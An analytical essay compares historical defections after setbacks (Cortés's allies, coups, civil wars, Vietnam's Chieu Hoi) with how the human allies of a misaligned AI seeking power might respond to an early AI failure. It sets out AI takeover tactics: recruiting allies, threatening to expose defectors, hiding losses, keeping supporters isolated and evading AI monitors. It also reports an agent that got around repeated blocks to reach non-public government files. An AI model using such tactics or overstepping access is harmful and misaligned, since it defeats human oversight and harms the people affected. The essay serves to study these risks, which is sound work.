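Several times as many Spaniards died in the first defeat as in the second, so the size of the loss can't explain why Tlaxcala stayed with the Spanish in 1520 and left them in 1521.

Old enmity gave Tlaxcala a reason to reject the Mexica offer and helps to explain why its troops didn't change sides a year later. But the enmity lasted throughout July 1521, so it can't explain why they left and then returned within a fortnight. Bargains are also an incomplete explanation. A share of the conquest was worth nothing if Cortés lost, so the promise of one would have become less persuasive just when he needed it most.

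Fear of Mexica revenge could lead allies to stay with the Spaniards or to leave them. In 1520 it gave Tlaxcala a reason to stay, because the Mexica might attack Tlaxcala whatever it did and the Spaniards could help defend it. In 1521 Mexica threats helped drive the allies away. Going home may have looked safer then because the besieged Mexica could not easily pursue anyone.

The allies' changing estimates of who would win best explain the events of 1521, because they account for both the departure and the return. They probably mattered in 1520 too. Maxixcatzin reportedly argued, among other things, that the Spaniards would recover, and the victory at Otumba gave him some evidence for this.

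The allies also faced different choices in the two years. In 1520 Tlaxcala's rulers had to decide whether to kill the Spaniards, which they could not have undone. In 1521 the allied forces could leave for a while and return if Cortés survived. Allies are more likely to leave when they can do so easily and temporarily, but they can also return more easily. This judgement is based on two poorly documented events, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

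Navarrete describes these states as a coalition of separate armies with separate aims, rather than simply as followers of Cortés. The Chalca wanted to regain the freedom they had lost in a conquest fifty years earlier, Texcoco wanted more power, and Tlaxcala wanted to win a long and bloody rivalry. They agreed on little except defeating the Mexica. He thinks that Cortés would have preferred to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but that the allies made him spend months taking away its tributaries first. The New York Review of Books, discussing the work of the historian Matthew Restall, likewise describes the Spaniards as one small faction among many.

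On this view, the allies who left in July 1521 were withdrawing from a joint war that looked lost, rather than abandoning a leader. Their reasons for fighting had never depended on Cortés, which would help explain why they returned so readily. Townsend gives Spanish technology a larger role, arguing that it allowed the Spaniards to keep their allies. Both views may be right, since a state with its own reasons for attacking the Mexica would still want a partner that could win.

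### Kokotajlo's precedent for an AI takeover

Carl Shulman and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, have both used the conquest as an analogy for AI. Kokotajlo made the fullest case in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He compares Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each began with a tiny share of the region's power, knew little about the region, and faced divisions on his own side. Their technology was better but, in Kokotajlo's view, not overwhelmingly so. He credits much of their success to experience and diplomatic cunning, including their skill in finding local allies.

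He concludes that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable conditions is less implausible than people sometimes think. It would not need godlike technology. People advised by AI systems might defeat other people, and the AI advisers might end up as the real rulers.

Kokotajlo mentions changes of allegiance in a single line about the city-states: "Some join him at first, and then abandon him later." He doesn't discuss why they left or mention that many came back, so his essay is little help in judging the effect of a setback, although Mexico is one of the better examples.

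Kokotajlo also writes, mistakenly, that Tlaxcala was thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs when Cortés took shelter there. Tlaxcala was an independent enemy that the Mexica had failed to conquer. The mistake matters because a restless subject might join a newcomer who looks likely to win, whereas Tlaxcala had its own reason to fight the Mexica, whoever looked likely to win. Kokotajlo places Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés after the Noche Triste, which is wrong on the usual dating but close to Vázquez Morales's view.

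Other parts of the story are doubtful. Kokotajlo says Cortés ruled Tenochtitlan through its captive emperor, Moctezuma, before a rival Spanish force landed. Townsend argues that Cortés probably seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when that force arrived, and later invented the months of control to strengthen his legal position. Kokotajlo also says the conquistadors were cut off from resupply, which is hard to reconcile with the ships. Navarrete rejects the idea that Cortés was unusually cunning, because everything he knew about local politics came from local people through his interpreter, Malintzin.

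Readers of the essay objected most strongly that it neglected disease. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases devastated American societies and did more to bring them down than technology or strategy. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's conquests, and that even a society that had lost nine-tenths of its strength would have been far larger than the invading force. Barnett held that a society suffering such losses may no longer be able to organise a defence at all. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories.

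Disease probably matters less for explaining allegiance. Townsend doubts that smallpox decided the war, because it killed people on both sides. It also can't explain why allied armies left in early July 1521 and returned in the middle of the month.

Kokotajlo chose these three conquests because they succeeded, and three cases are too few to show how often such conquests succeed. He denies cherry-picking. He argues that three great conquests by people from one small region in one period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and he says the conquistadors did not have many failures. But he found the third case by looking for another success, and he did not count the failures. Critics pointed out that Europeans made much slower progress against the Maya, whose many small states had no single capital to capture, and achieved little in China or Japan for centuries.

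## What coups, civil wars and amnesties show in comparison

The episodes from France, Moscow and Mexico are famous partly because armies, officials or allies deserted someone at a dramatic moment, and defeats that changed nobody's allegiance are easier to forget.

Selective coverage can make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose that 100 leaders suffer a serious setback and ten of them lose their following as a result. If historians write about nine of those ten and nine of the other ninety, half the recorded cases are reversals, although the true rate is one in ten.

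Nazi Germany shows how easy it is to overlook setbacks that did not lead to revolt. People remember 20 July 1944, when a group of officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and seize power, but they are less likely to ask why his earlier defeats had not already turned the army against him. Orbach, who has written a book about the plots against Hitler, says both the plotters and their enemies thought soldiers would not follow the senior officers while Hitler was alive, however badly the war was going.

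Researchers can reduce this bias by counting every case of a certain kind, including the failures.

### How officers choose sides in a coup

For *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He also drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, mostly in Ghana.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, as in his account of the Moscow coup. He rejects the view of some writers that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the view of others that it is a vote among officers, who back whoever they think ought to rule. He thinks officers mainly want to avoid ending up on the losing side or starting a civil war. If he is right, when plotters lose a tank regiment, having fewer tanks hurts them less than other officers hearing about the loss and expecting each other to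 react.

Singh illustrates this with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Suppose an officer prefers the government. He gets 2 if he and the rest of the army both back it, 1 if they all back the plotters, and 0 if he and the army are on opposite sides. If q is the chance that the rest of the army backs the plotters, joining them is worth q to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − q), so he joins when q is above 2/3. An officer who prefers the plotters by the same margin joins when 2q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 1/3. If a rumour lowers q from 0.7 to 0.6, the first officer goes back to the government, but the second still joins the plotters.

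The interviews support this account. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that they had picked the side more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. The Strategy Bridge adds that this helps explain why coups are rarely bloody, since officers don't want to sacrifice their men for a lost cause.

In the worldwide data, higher-ranking coup plotters are more likely to succeed. Singh argues this is because generals can more easily convince everyone that the army is already behind them. Coups are also more likely to succeed in countries where earlier coups have succeeded, which he attributes to expectations too.

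But Sutton (2016) points out, in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, that these are the only two patterns in the worldwide data that support the theory. Both have other possible explanations. Generals also command more troops, so they would do better even if coups were battles. According to The Strategy Bridge, past failures would probably not put many officers off a respected new leader, because the officers could blame those failures on the incompetence of earlier plotters.

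The Strategy Bridge also questions one of Singh's Ghanaian cases. In 1967, plotters took control of the news and created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting. Then some middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested them. Singh presents this as a near success for good messaging, but it is also a case of a few committed opponents stopping a side that seemed to be winning.

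Orbach complains that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh's study, by starting in 1950, leaves out coups in which ideology mattered. He describes two such coups, both of which involved reversals. In the early afternoon of 20 July 1944, the plotters swayed many German officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. Late that afternoon, after Propaganda Minister Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of the plotters' supporters began to desert them.

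In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers led by junior officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo. For a few hours, some undecided officers seemed to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered his generals to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against them himself if the generals didn't. The rebels' senior allies abandoned them, and by the fourth day their own soldiers were deserting.

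In both cases, news from the top changed what officers expected of each other, as Singh's theory would suggest, but it did so because of what soldiers believed about Hitler and the emperor. Anderson (2016) makes a related objection in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, arguing that researchers should start with a country's attitude to coups, because a place where bloodless coups are routine is very different from one where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy.

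Singh's list is less useful for estimating how often reversals happen. He counts a coup as successful if it removes the government for at least a week and the new one is substantively different, so a junta whose supporters deserted it on the tenth day would count as a success. A failed coup counts as one failure whether half the army joined and then left or nobody joined at all. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* also finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. The list therefore omits the many plots that looked hopeless, and the success rate of about one half applies only to plots that somebody thought worth trying.

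### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Troops went to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission, and commanders organised teams to arrest politicians. Early the next morning the assembly voted to end martial law, and the troops soon withdrew. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five commanders to between nine and eighteen years in prison.

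The court found that the commanders had obeyed Yoon but that many of their subordinates had been slow to act. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) gives the fullest account in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년"*. Lee Jin-woo, who led the command that defends the capital, had written a plan for sealing off the assembly the day before. During the night, Yoon told him to have his men carry the lawmakers out of the chamber one by one, and Lee passed on an order to remove them. But he had also told his troops to go unarmed, and they didn't use direct physical force. The judges counted this in his favour, though they attributed the lack of violence to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to resistance from citizens.

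The army chief, Park An-su, issued a decree banning all political activity, but he also forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded those forces, was the most active in trying to stop the vote. He still received the shortest sentence, partly because he had cooperated with investigators from the start. Changing sides after the failure therefore helped him, though it didn't keep him out of prison.

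Prosecutors argued that the commanders had acted for private gain and to advance their careers, according to 凤凰网's *涉嫌参与“戒严内乱”，韩多名前高级将领获刑超10年* (2026). That would make them opportunists, but at least one of them, military counterintelligence head Yeo In-hyung, looks more like a planner. The court found that he had met Yoon several times beforehand to discuss the details. On 4 December 2026, an appeals court sentenced Yeo to ten years and Yoon to 23 in a separate case over drone flights into North Korea. The flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

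Other officers' roles remain disputed. The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that in October, in another trial, a court acquitted two former generals of helping to plan martial law a few hours before Yoon declared it. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and by September an appeals court was reviewing the sentence.

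As in Moscow in 1991, military leaders gave orders that their subordinates carried out without much energy, and Yoon's attempt collapsed without large units changing sides. The case is a doubtful test of Singh's theory because he defines a coup attempt as an effort to overthrow the government, and Yoon headed the government. The soldiers may have held back because they expected Yoon to fail, disliked the order or feared prosecution. The court could convict their commanders without deciding what the soldiers' motive was.

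### Why armed groups sometimes leave the strongest side

Officers in a coup usually belong to one army and expect to go on serving in it, whereas groups in a civil war often have their own fighters and territory, and may have as much to fear from a victorious ally as from an enemy. Christia (2012), in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, argues that these groups want to be on the winning side only if they trust the winner not to strip them of power afterwards. Since nobody can make the winner keep a promise not to do so, a weak group may prefer to leave a strong ally and prolong the war.

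In Afghanistan in May 1997, the Uzbek leader Abdul Malik Pahlawan agreed to share power with the Taliban, who then marched into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later he realised he would have less power than he had hoped. He joined two other groups and drove the Taliban out, as MIT News' *How civil wars evolve* recounts. He turned on the Taliban just after they had taken a major city with his help, not after a setback, and their success seems to have alarmed him.

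Christia thinks each group looks for an alliance just large enough to win, because a bigger one would leave it with a smaller share of power. Suppose three groups have strengths of 45, 35 and 20, and winning allies divide power in proportion to strength. The smallest group could win with either of the others. It would get 20/65 of the power (31 per cent) with the strongest group and 20/55 (36 per cent) with the middle one, so it joins the middle one.

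Now the strongest group loses a battle and falls from 45 to 30. The smallest group can still win with it, since 30 + 20 is more than 35, and its share would now be 20/50, or 40 per cent. So it changes sides and joins the group that just lost. If the defeat had cut the strongest group to 10, the two together would have had only 30 against 35, and the smallest group would have had no reason to join. In this example, the strongest group gains an ally after a moderate setback, and only a severe one would prevent that.

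That is close to the opposite of an allegiance cascade. Christia does expect groups to rush to a side that is about to win outright, and she writes that the Taliban's ranks were full of other groups' former fighters by the time they reached Kabul. When no side is that close to winning, she expects groups to realign often, especially where power is evenly balanced.

She also expects defeats to split groups from within, because some factions bear more of the losses than others and their local leaders lose confidence. She expects victories to hold a group together. Across the multiparty civil wars she studied, alliances changed about once every three years on average, and 46 per cent of the original groups in each war split internally in some way. Realignment is therefore common, but these figures don't show how many defeats were not followed by it.

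Reviewers admired the book but found cases that don't fit its argument. In McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2*, Costantino Pischedda points out that Bosnia's Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993, when the Serbs were even stronger than at the start of the war. The two made peace the next year because of American pressure. He also thinks Christia neglects the costs of a longer war. A group that leaves an oversized alliance for one just big enough to win may get a larger share if it wins, but it is also more likely to lose everything.

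Zachariah Mampilly, another contributor, objects that Christia pays too little attention to followers. In Sri Lanka in 2004, Karuna Amman, a senior commander of the rebel Tamil Tigers, broke with the movement after the government offered him inducements. Many Tamils from his own region stayed loyal to the Tigers, and the two sides killed each other in large numbers. In southern Sudan, too, many fighters refused to follow commanders who had joined the government. A leader who changes sides may therefore bring much less strength with him than he had before.

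### Money and local enemies

Seymour (2014), in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, gives a different explanation, based on Sudan. He argues that where the state is weak and there are few obstacles to switching, armed groups change sides for material gain or to get military help against local rivals. Such a group might not care much who wins the national war. If its local rival joins the rebels, it has a reason to join the government even if the rebels are winning.

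Sudan's current war, between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), offers some support for this. Since capturing El-Fasher, the RSF has made no major progress in the Kordofan region. The New Arab reports that its tribal commanders now have less plunder to share and fight each other more often over land and resources, which could push some of them to change sides. ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* reports that two senior commanders, both from a clan at the core of the RSF's Arab support, have defected to the army.

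These defections followed a loss of momentum, but it is hard to tell whether people left because they no longer expected their side to win or because stalled offensives also bring less money and more local quarrels. Horn Review reports that two high-ranking generals in Blue Nile, in the south-east, defected in opposite directions in April 2026. Unless they disagreed about who was likely to win, at least one of them must have had another reason to switch.

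If Seymour is right, a setback matters most when it stops a leader from paying or protecting his supporters. A rich leader could keep his supporters after losing several battles, but could lose their support without a defeat if he ran out of money. Christia argues that some supporters may also leave because their leader is doing too well. Both arguments suggest that armed groups care a lot about what would happen to them after a victory, though who is likely to win can still matter.

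### Lincoln's offer to the Confederates

Some governments have tried to start a reversal by inviting their enemies' supporters back during the fighting. But the French amnesty of 1816 came after Napoleon had been defeated, too late to persuade anyone to leave him.

On 8 December 1863, during the American Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln offered to pardon people who had taken part in the southern rebellion if they swore to support the Constitution. HISTORY.com's *President Lincoln issues Proclamation of Amnesty and Reconstruction* (2009) says that they would also get their property back, but that the highest Confederate officials and military leaders were excluded. The offer did not restore ownership of slaves. Rare Book Hub describes a draft in Lincoln's papers under which rebels could count on a pardon only if they came in voluntarily to claim it before they were captured. Other prisoners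 would have depended on Lincoln's personal clemency.

The Confederacy had lost the Battle of Gettysburg in July 1863, and the Union had gained control of the Mississippi River. Seven weeks after the proclamation, the Union general John Rawlins wrote to his wife that many men were deserting the Confederate army to take the oath. The letter, reproduced by Civil War Notebook, is useful because he wrote it at the time, but he gave no numbers, relied on reports, and wanted the policy to work.

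Confederate soldiers were already deserting before Lincoln made his offer. In August 1863, after Gettysburg, the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, announced a pardon for his own deserters because executing some hadn't stopped others from leaving (Virginia Tech's *Memoir 3, Page 24, Amnesty for Deserters*). Some of the men Rawlins heard about might have left anyway. Lincoln's offer may have done more to persuade deserters to cross to Union lines instead of hiding at home than to persuade loyal soldiers to desert.

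### Chieu Hoi in Vietnam

South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme is much better documented. From April 1963, the government invited members of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, to give themselves up. Those who did received a pardon, stayed at a centre for 45 to 60 days and could learn a trade. They could then go home, with six months' exemption from military service. To qualify, they had to come in voluntarily while they could still fight. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973) collects the official figures, which add up to 193,324 returns by the end of 1971.

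| Year | Recorded returns | Viet Cong fighters who returned, as a share of estimated Viet Cong strength | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | | Programme starts, and President Diem is overthrown in November |
| 1964 | 5,417 | | Governments in Saigon rise and fall |
| 1965 | 11,123 | | |
| 1966 | 20,242 | | Programme expands |
| 1967 | 27,178 | 8% | |
| 1968 | 18,171 | 7% | Communist Tet Offensive |
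| 1969 | 47,023 | 20% | Government extends its control of the countryside |
| 1970 | 32,565 | 12% | |
| 1971 | 20,357 | 8% | Political uncertainty before national elections |

The totals are probably too high. American advisers thought only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 or so returnees were genuine, and in 1969 officials were still trying to remove inflated figures. The later totals include more than 16,000 porters, draft dodgers and others who were neither Viet Cong fighters nor political workers. Some returnees were Viet Cong agents. Koch also reports that about 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in one province in a single week of November 1964, when nobody was ready to receive them. That would be about three quarters of the recorded returns for the whole year, so either the story is exaggerated or the programme missed many of them.

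A captured Viet Cong document from April 1971 is easier to trust, because the Viet Cong had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own losses. It reported that in some districts half the local guerrillas had joined the government side, and that many Viet Cong kept the government's Chieu Hoi letters. Keeping a letter was an easy way to hedge while continuing to serve.

Fewer people came back when the government inviting them ran into trouble. About 1,700 came in during May 1963, but by November, when army officers overthrew President Diem, fewer than 100 a month were doing so. Few people wanted to surrender to a government that might not last long enough to keep its promises.

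The Tet Offensive of early 1968 first shocked the government, then became a setback for the Viet Cong, who failed to hold territory or start a general uprising. Returns fell by a third that year because the countryside was insecure. They were rising again by December, according to a bulletin from the time quoted in Psywarrior's *The Nguyen Trai PSYOP Campaign*, and in 1969 they were more than two and a half times as high as in 1968. Returns therefore rose after the Viet Cong's setback, but only many months later.

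Lower hopes of a Viet Cong victory do not explain the whole rise. The government also moved into areas the Viet Cong had controlled, which gave more people a chance to escape, and extended the programme to individual villages. The fall after 1969 is just as hard to interpret. Viet Cong recruitment dropped by over 60 per cent between 1969 and 1970, and the insurgency came to depend more on soldiers from North Vietnam, who rarely defected. In 1969, when a fifth of the Viet Cong's estimated strength defected, only 368 of the roughly 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers in the South did. They faced much the same war, but could not go home to their families if they defected.

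How people joined also seems to have affected how long they stayed. In one set of interviews with Viet Cong defectors, those who had been forced to join had served a median of 7.5 months before leaving, compared with 36 months for volunteers. This would fit with volunteers being more committed, but the figures leave out everyone who never defected.

The Tet Offensive also tested whether returnees would change sides again. Some officials had feared that they would help the Viet Cong when the great uprising came. Koch found no record that any did, and many fought hard to defend the centres where they were staying. She had worked on the programme and relied largely on its officials, so she may have missed some exceptions. But the Viet Cong could punish defection with death, so going back was very dangerous.

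### What people expected

The Chieu Hoi records are unusual because researchers asked people why they had left. For *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, Carrier and Thomson (1966) interviewed many former Viet Cong and studied personnel cards for more than a thousand. According to Koch's summary, military pressure helped drive people out, but few interviewees mentioned Viet Cong defeats or losses as a reason. They talked more about hunger, illness, fear of death, tight supervision and their families. Some doubted that the Viet Cong could take the South, but many still expected them to win.

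Those people were leaving the side they thought would win. A researcher who saw only the number of defections might have taken them as evidence that confidence in the Viet Cong was collapsing. The defectors were under the government's control when they were interviewed, so they may not have told interviewers everything. But their position gave them a reason to predict a government victory, which makes it more believable that they really expected the Viet Cong to win.

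The motives of people who stayed could also be unclear. Most prisoners of war knew about Chieu Hoi, Koch writes, but had feared that the government would mistreat them or had been captured before they could defect. Until their capture, they would have looked loyal in any count of defections.

Counts of coups, alliances and returns can show when people changed sides and sometimes which kinds of people did so first. To learn whether a setback had changed their minds about who would win, researchers would need to ask the same people privately before and after it, including those who never changed sides. Neither Singh's list of coups nor Christia's list of alliances contains such evidence, and the Chieu Hoi interviewers met people only after they had defected.

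## Would an early AI setback turn its human allies back?

There is no known case of people knowingly joining a misaligned AI in a struggle for power, so researchers cannot interview defectors as they did with the Viet Cong. Predictions about what an AI's supporters would do after a setback therefore rest on argument, much of it about what the AI could offer people and how much it would need them.

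### What people have argued so far

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman gives one of the more detailed accounts of how an AI that had escaped control might gain human allies. It could hand over some technology at once, which a government could test. Nobody could verify its promises about how it would treat allies after winning, but fear might still lead people to accept them. Shulman imagines an AI that could kill most people and would protect only those who surrendered. Many might then surrender themselves or their countries.

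Shulman also thinks an AI could become a Schelling point, a choice people settle on without discussing it because each expects the others to make it. Groups that resent the existing order, but won't accept one another as leaders, could gather around the AI as the Aztecs' enemies gathered around Cortés. He adds that the conquerors gradually subjugated these allies too.

The coalition might not have to be large if the AI improved its allies' weapons. Shulman compares this to the American invasions of Iraq, in which he recalls a casualty ratio of roughly 100 to 1 in America's favor, largely because American weapons were better aimed. He thinks rebellion would be hopeless once an AI ruled a territory, because the AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in their phones. People would have to stop a takeover long before that.

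His account makes an early failure plausible. If several AI systems wanted power, some might act before they were ready because they expected newer systems to replace them. But an AI could also wait. If it had secretly gained control of the computers it ran on, people might go on building robots and factories for it, believing all was well. In that case, the AI would have no knowing allies who might switch sides after a setback.

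One commenter on an online forum about AI risk suggested that humanity would fight back once it saw warning signs, since people in civil wars and revolutions often start fighting very suddenly when they see a chance to coordinate and win. The commenter added that uniting against an AI should be easier because almost everybody would lose if it won, whereas civil wars divide people with competing interests. But the commenter thought this was a weak reason for confidence, given humanity's record on other global problems.

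Another commenter imagined living under aliens who were as bad at coordinating and keeping promises as people are. If the aliens built AI systems, the commenter would probably side with the AIs, expecting a decent chance of a reward from them and very little from the aliens. One reply was that AIs able to make trustworthy promises could trade with people, and so might not need a violent takeover. Another was that an AI might keep its small promises while people could still punish it, and break the large ones later.

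Another writer, half joking, expected some helpers to share the AI's aims and others to love the AI itself, whatever its aims. The second group would be very committed supporters.

More recent research has focused on people who use AI to seize power for themselves. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think a coup leader is less likely to use an obviously misaligned AI. But he might unknowingly use one that hides its aims, and it might take power from him after his coup succeeded. His followers would have been helping a misaligned AI while thinking they were backing him.

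### Why a failure might send people back

An opportunist sides with the AI in return for a share of a victory that hasn't happened yet. That share may never have been worth much, and it becomes worth less to him if the AI fails at something important.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model of war to explain why promises would be a problem. In this model, fighting destroys resources, so there is usually some way to divide them that both sides would prefer to war. But the sides may fail to agree if neither can trust the other to stick to the division. This is more likely when one side is rapidly getting stronger, because an AI that accepts half the resources this year may be able to take all of them next year.

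The AI's human allies would face the same problem that Goldstein sees in a bargain between AI and humanity. Their help would bring the AI closer to the point where it no longer had to keep its word to them. Tlaxcala's leaders reportedly refused the Mexica offer in 1520 for a similar reason. Supporters who had put these doubts aside because the AI seemed certain to win might take them more seriously after an early setback.

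A first failure might also change opinion more than later ones. Supporters who had never seen a very capable AI reach its limits may have assumed it could do almost anything. If it announced that a city would surrender within a week and the city was still holding out a month later, they would learn that it could be wrong about its own strength.

Human institutions would have some advantages in winning people back. A government can publish the terms of a pardon, and independent courts may hold it to them, whereas no court could make a victorious AI keep its promises. Returning supporters could also bring valuable information, such as where the AI's computers were.

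### Why they might stay

The AI would probably have a record of everything its supporters had told it and done for it. It could threaten to expose anyone who left, and exposure might mean prison. Even after a defeat, a single surviving copy of the AI could publish the record, and supporters might fear that it would.

Surviving copies could also keep the AI's human allies hopeful. Shulman suspects that AIs bent on a takeover might not care much about losing individual copies, because developers create and destroy copies all the time during training. Such an AI might accept enormous losses if some copies survived with the means to rebuild. But he notes that rebuilding an industrial economy would take either a huge amount of equipment or much better technology than exists now, so an early AI wouldn't have this option. Its supporters still couldn't easily tell whether it was finished. In July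 1944, German officers' support for the plot against Hitler depended heavily on whether they thought he was dead. After a raid on a data centre, no announcement could settle whether the AI had survived, because nobody would know how many copies there had been.

Some supporters would also expect the AI to recover. They might be right, since an AI's abilities could grow much faster than a defeated general's.

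Nearly all of these reasons depend on circumstances. For example, a supporter's fear of exposure matters much less if the government already knows what he did and has offered to forgive it.

### Whether people would hear of the failure

A setback can't start a reversal if nobody knows about it, and an incident in Australia shows how slowly such news can spread. On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. The Australian government's Medicare statistics portal repeatedly blocked the model, but the model got around the blocks, gained access to non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described these events that September in *Press conference* (2026). By then, investigators had found no sign that the model had reached anyone's personal information.

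OpenAI found the problem in August, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in a message to a public mailbox. Five days later, the agency that runs the portal reported the message to Australia's cyber security centre. Albanese heard at the weekend and told the public on 24 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australian security agencies had not detected the breach themselves. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing two days before the announcement.

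OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for an AI agent's unauthorised access during internal training and evaluation. Nobody defected in this case. The agent wasn't looking for allies, and nobody had to choose between it and human control. Its attempt succeeded, so the failure was in the controls that should have stopped it. But if a successful intrusion into a government system can go unnoticed for weeks, a failed one probably can too.

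The order in which people found out also matters. For some weeks only OpenAI knew, then a few officials, then ministers, and finally everyone. If the news had been about a serious defeat for a hostile AI, the people who heard first could have quietly prepared to abandon it while its other supporters carried on. The AI, and any supporters who wanted to protect their position, would have had reason to suppress the news. A government might also keep quiet to protect an investigation.

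OpenAI has since announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. Faster disclosure could help make an AI's failures public, but only if the developer notices them.

Even common knowledge of the failure might not be enough, because supporters also need to know how other supporters have reacted. Davidson explains the problem in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Singh's research on coups. Suppose two thirds of an army prefers the existing government. If those soldiers all know this about each other, a rebel with the other third can't win. If they don't, a rebel with a tenth of the army might win by seizing the right buildings and claiming general support, provided nobody contradicts him. Plotters sometimes gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup. Each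 commander sees that no one objects and concludes that the others support it.

An AI might be able to keep supporters apart in the same way, especially if they dealt with it individually and never met. Each would know that the AI had failed but not whether anyone else was thinking of leaving. Officers who have served together can at least see each other's reactions. To start a reversal among isolated supporters, a government would probably have to publicise the first departures as well as the failure, without endangering those who had left.

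An AI's supporters would also have to believe reports of its setback. False reports of defections helped stop the Moscow coup in 1991, so supporters would have good reason to suspect a government of exaggerating. They would have reason to suspect the AI of hiding its losses, too.

### What a failure would reveal

People can roughly judge what losing half an army means for a general, but they would have much less evidence for judging what a setback means for an AI. Goldstein notes that AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure, that a war with an AI would involve new kinds of weapons, and that people and AIs might interpret the same information very differently.

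His model shows how this uncertainty can rule out a settlement. Suppose the two sides are contesting resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the AI can expect 50 from a war and humanity can expect 30. Any settlement that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is then better for both. But if people think the AI's chance is only 30 per cent, they expect 60 from a war while the AI still expects 50. Those expectations add up to 110, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both sides.

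A clear defeat could bring their estimates closer together and make a settlement possible. A settlement would relieve the AI's allies but also endanger them, because the AI might hand them over as part of the deal. An opportunist who foresaw this would want to make his own peace first.

The evidence could also go out of date quickly. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps. If an AI's strength doubled every six months, a defeat that halved it would set the AI back six months. Napoleon had no similar way to recover after Waterloo. But the AI's opponents would probably have AI systems of their own, and if those improved just as fast, the defeated AI would still be behind. Some forum commenters expect a conflict with AIs and people on both sides, and warn that the AIs on the human side might not be entirely reliable either.

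Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities to make war less likely. If such a cap worked, a defeat would also be better evidence of the AI's long-term prospects, because its supporters could no longer assume that it would soon become capable enough to recover.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a model to show why a large setback can matter less than a small one. In the model, aligned AI systems give people a share x of their resources, while misaligned ones keep everything for their own goals. Monitors detect a misaligned system with probability q and take away a fraction r of its resources. Misaligned systems therefore lose a fraction rq on average, and they spread when rq is less than x.

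The monitors may be AI systems from the same population, so they get worse at detection as misaligned systems become more common. If z is the misaligned share and q₀ is the rate of detection when every monitor is aligned, then

q = q₀(1 − z).

Suppose x is 0.1, r is 0.5 and q₀ is 0.4. Misaligned systems then break even when 0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − z) = 0.1, which gives z = 0.5. They take over if they start above half of the population and die out if they start below it. If a campaign cut their share from 75 to 55 per cent, they would grow back. Cutting it from 55 to 45 per cent would remove only half as many, but the rest would die out.

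This model includes no human allies, and real AI systems might not compete in this way. But it suggests that sensible supporters would care more about whether the AI could still recover than about how much it had lost. They probably couldn't find that out themselves, so they might follow better-informed people, such as the engineers who ran the AI's computers.

### Who the supporters are

The effect of a setback also depends on why people sided with the AI, and expecting it to win is only one possible reason. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older one, GPT-4o. Many users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend,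 about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 6 per cent did both.

Lai also found that many users objected to having no choice. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that same Sunday to bring the model back. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still campaigning for paying users to have access to the model.

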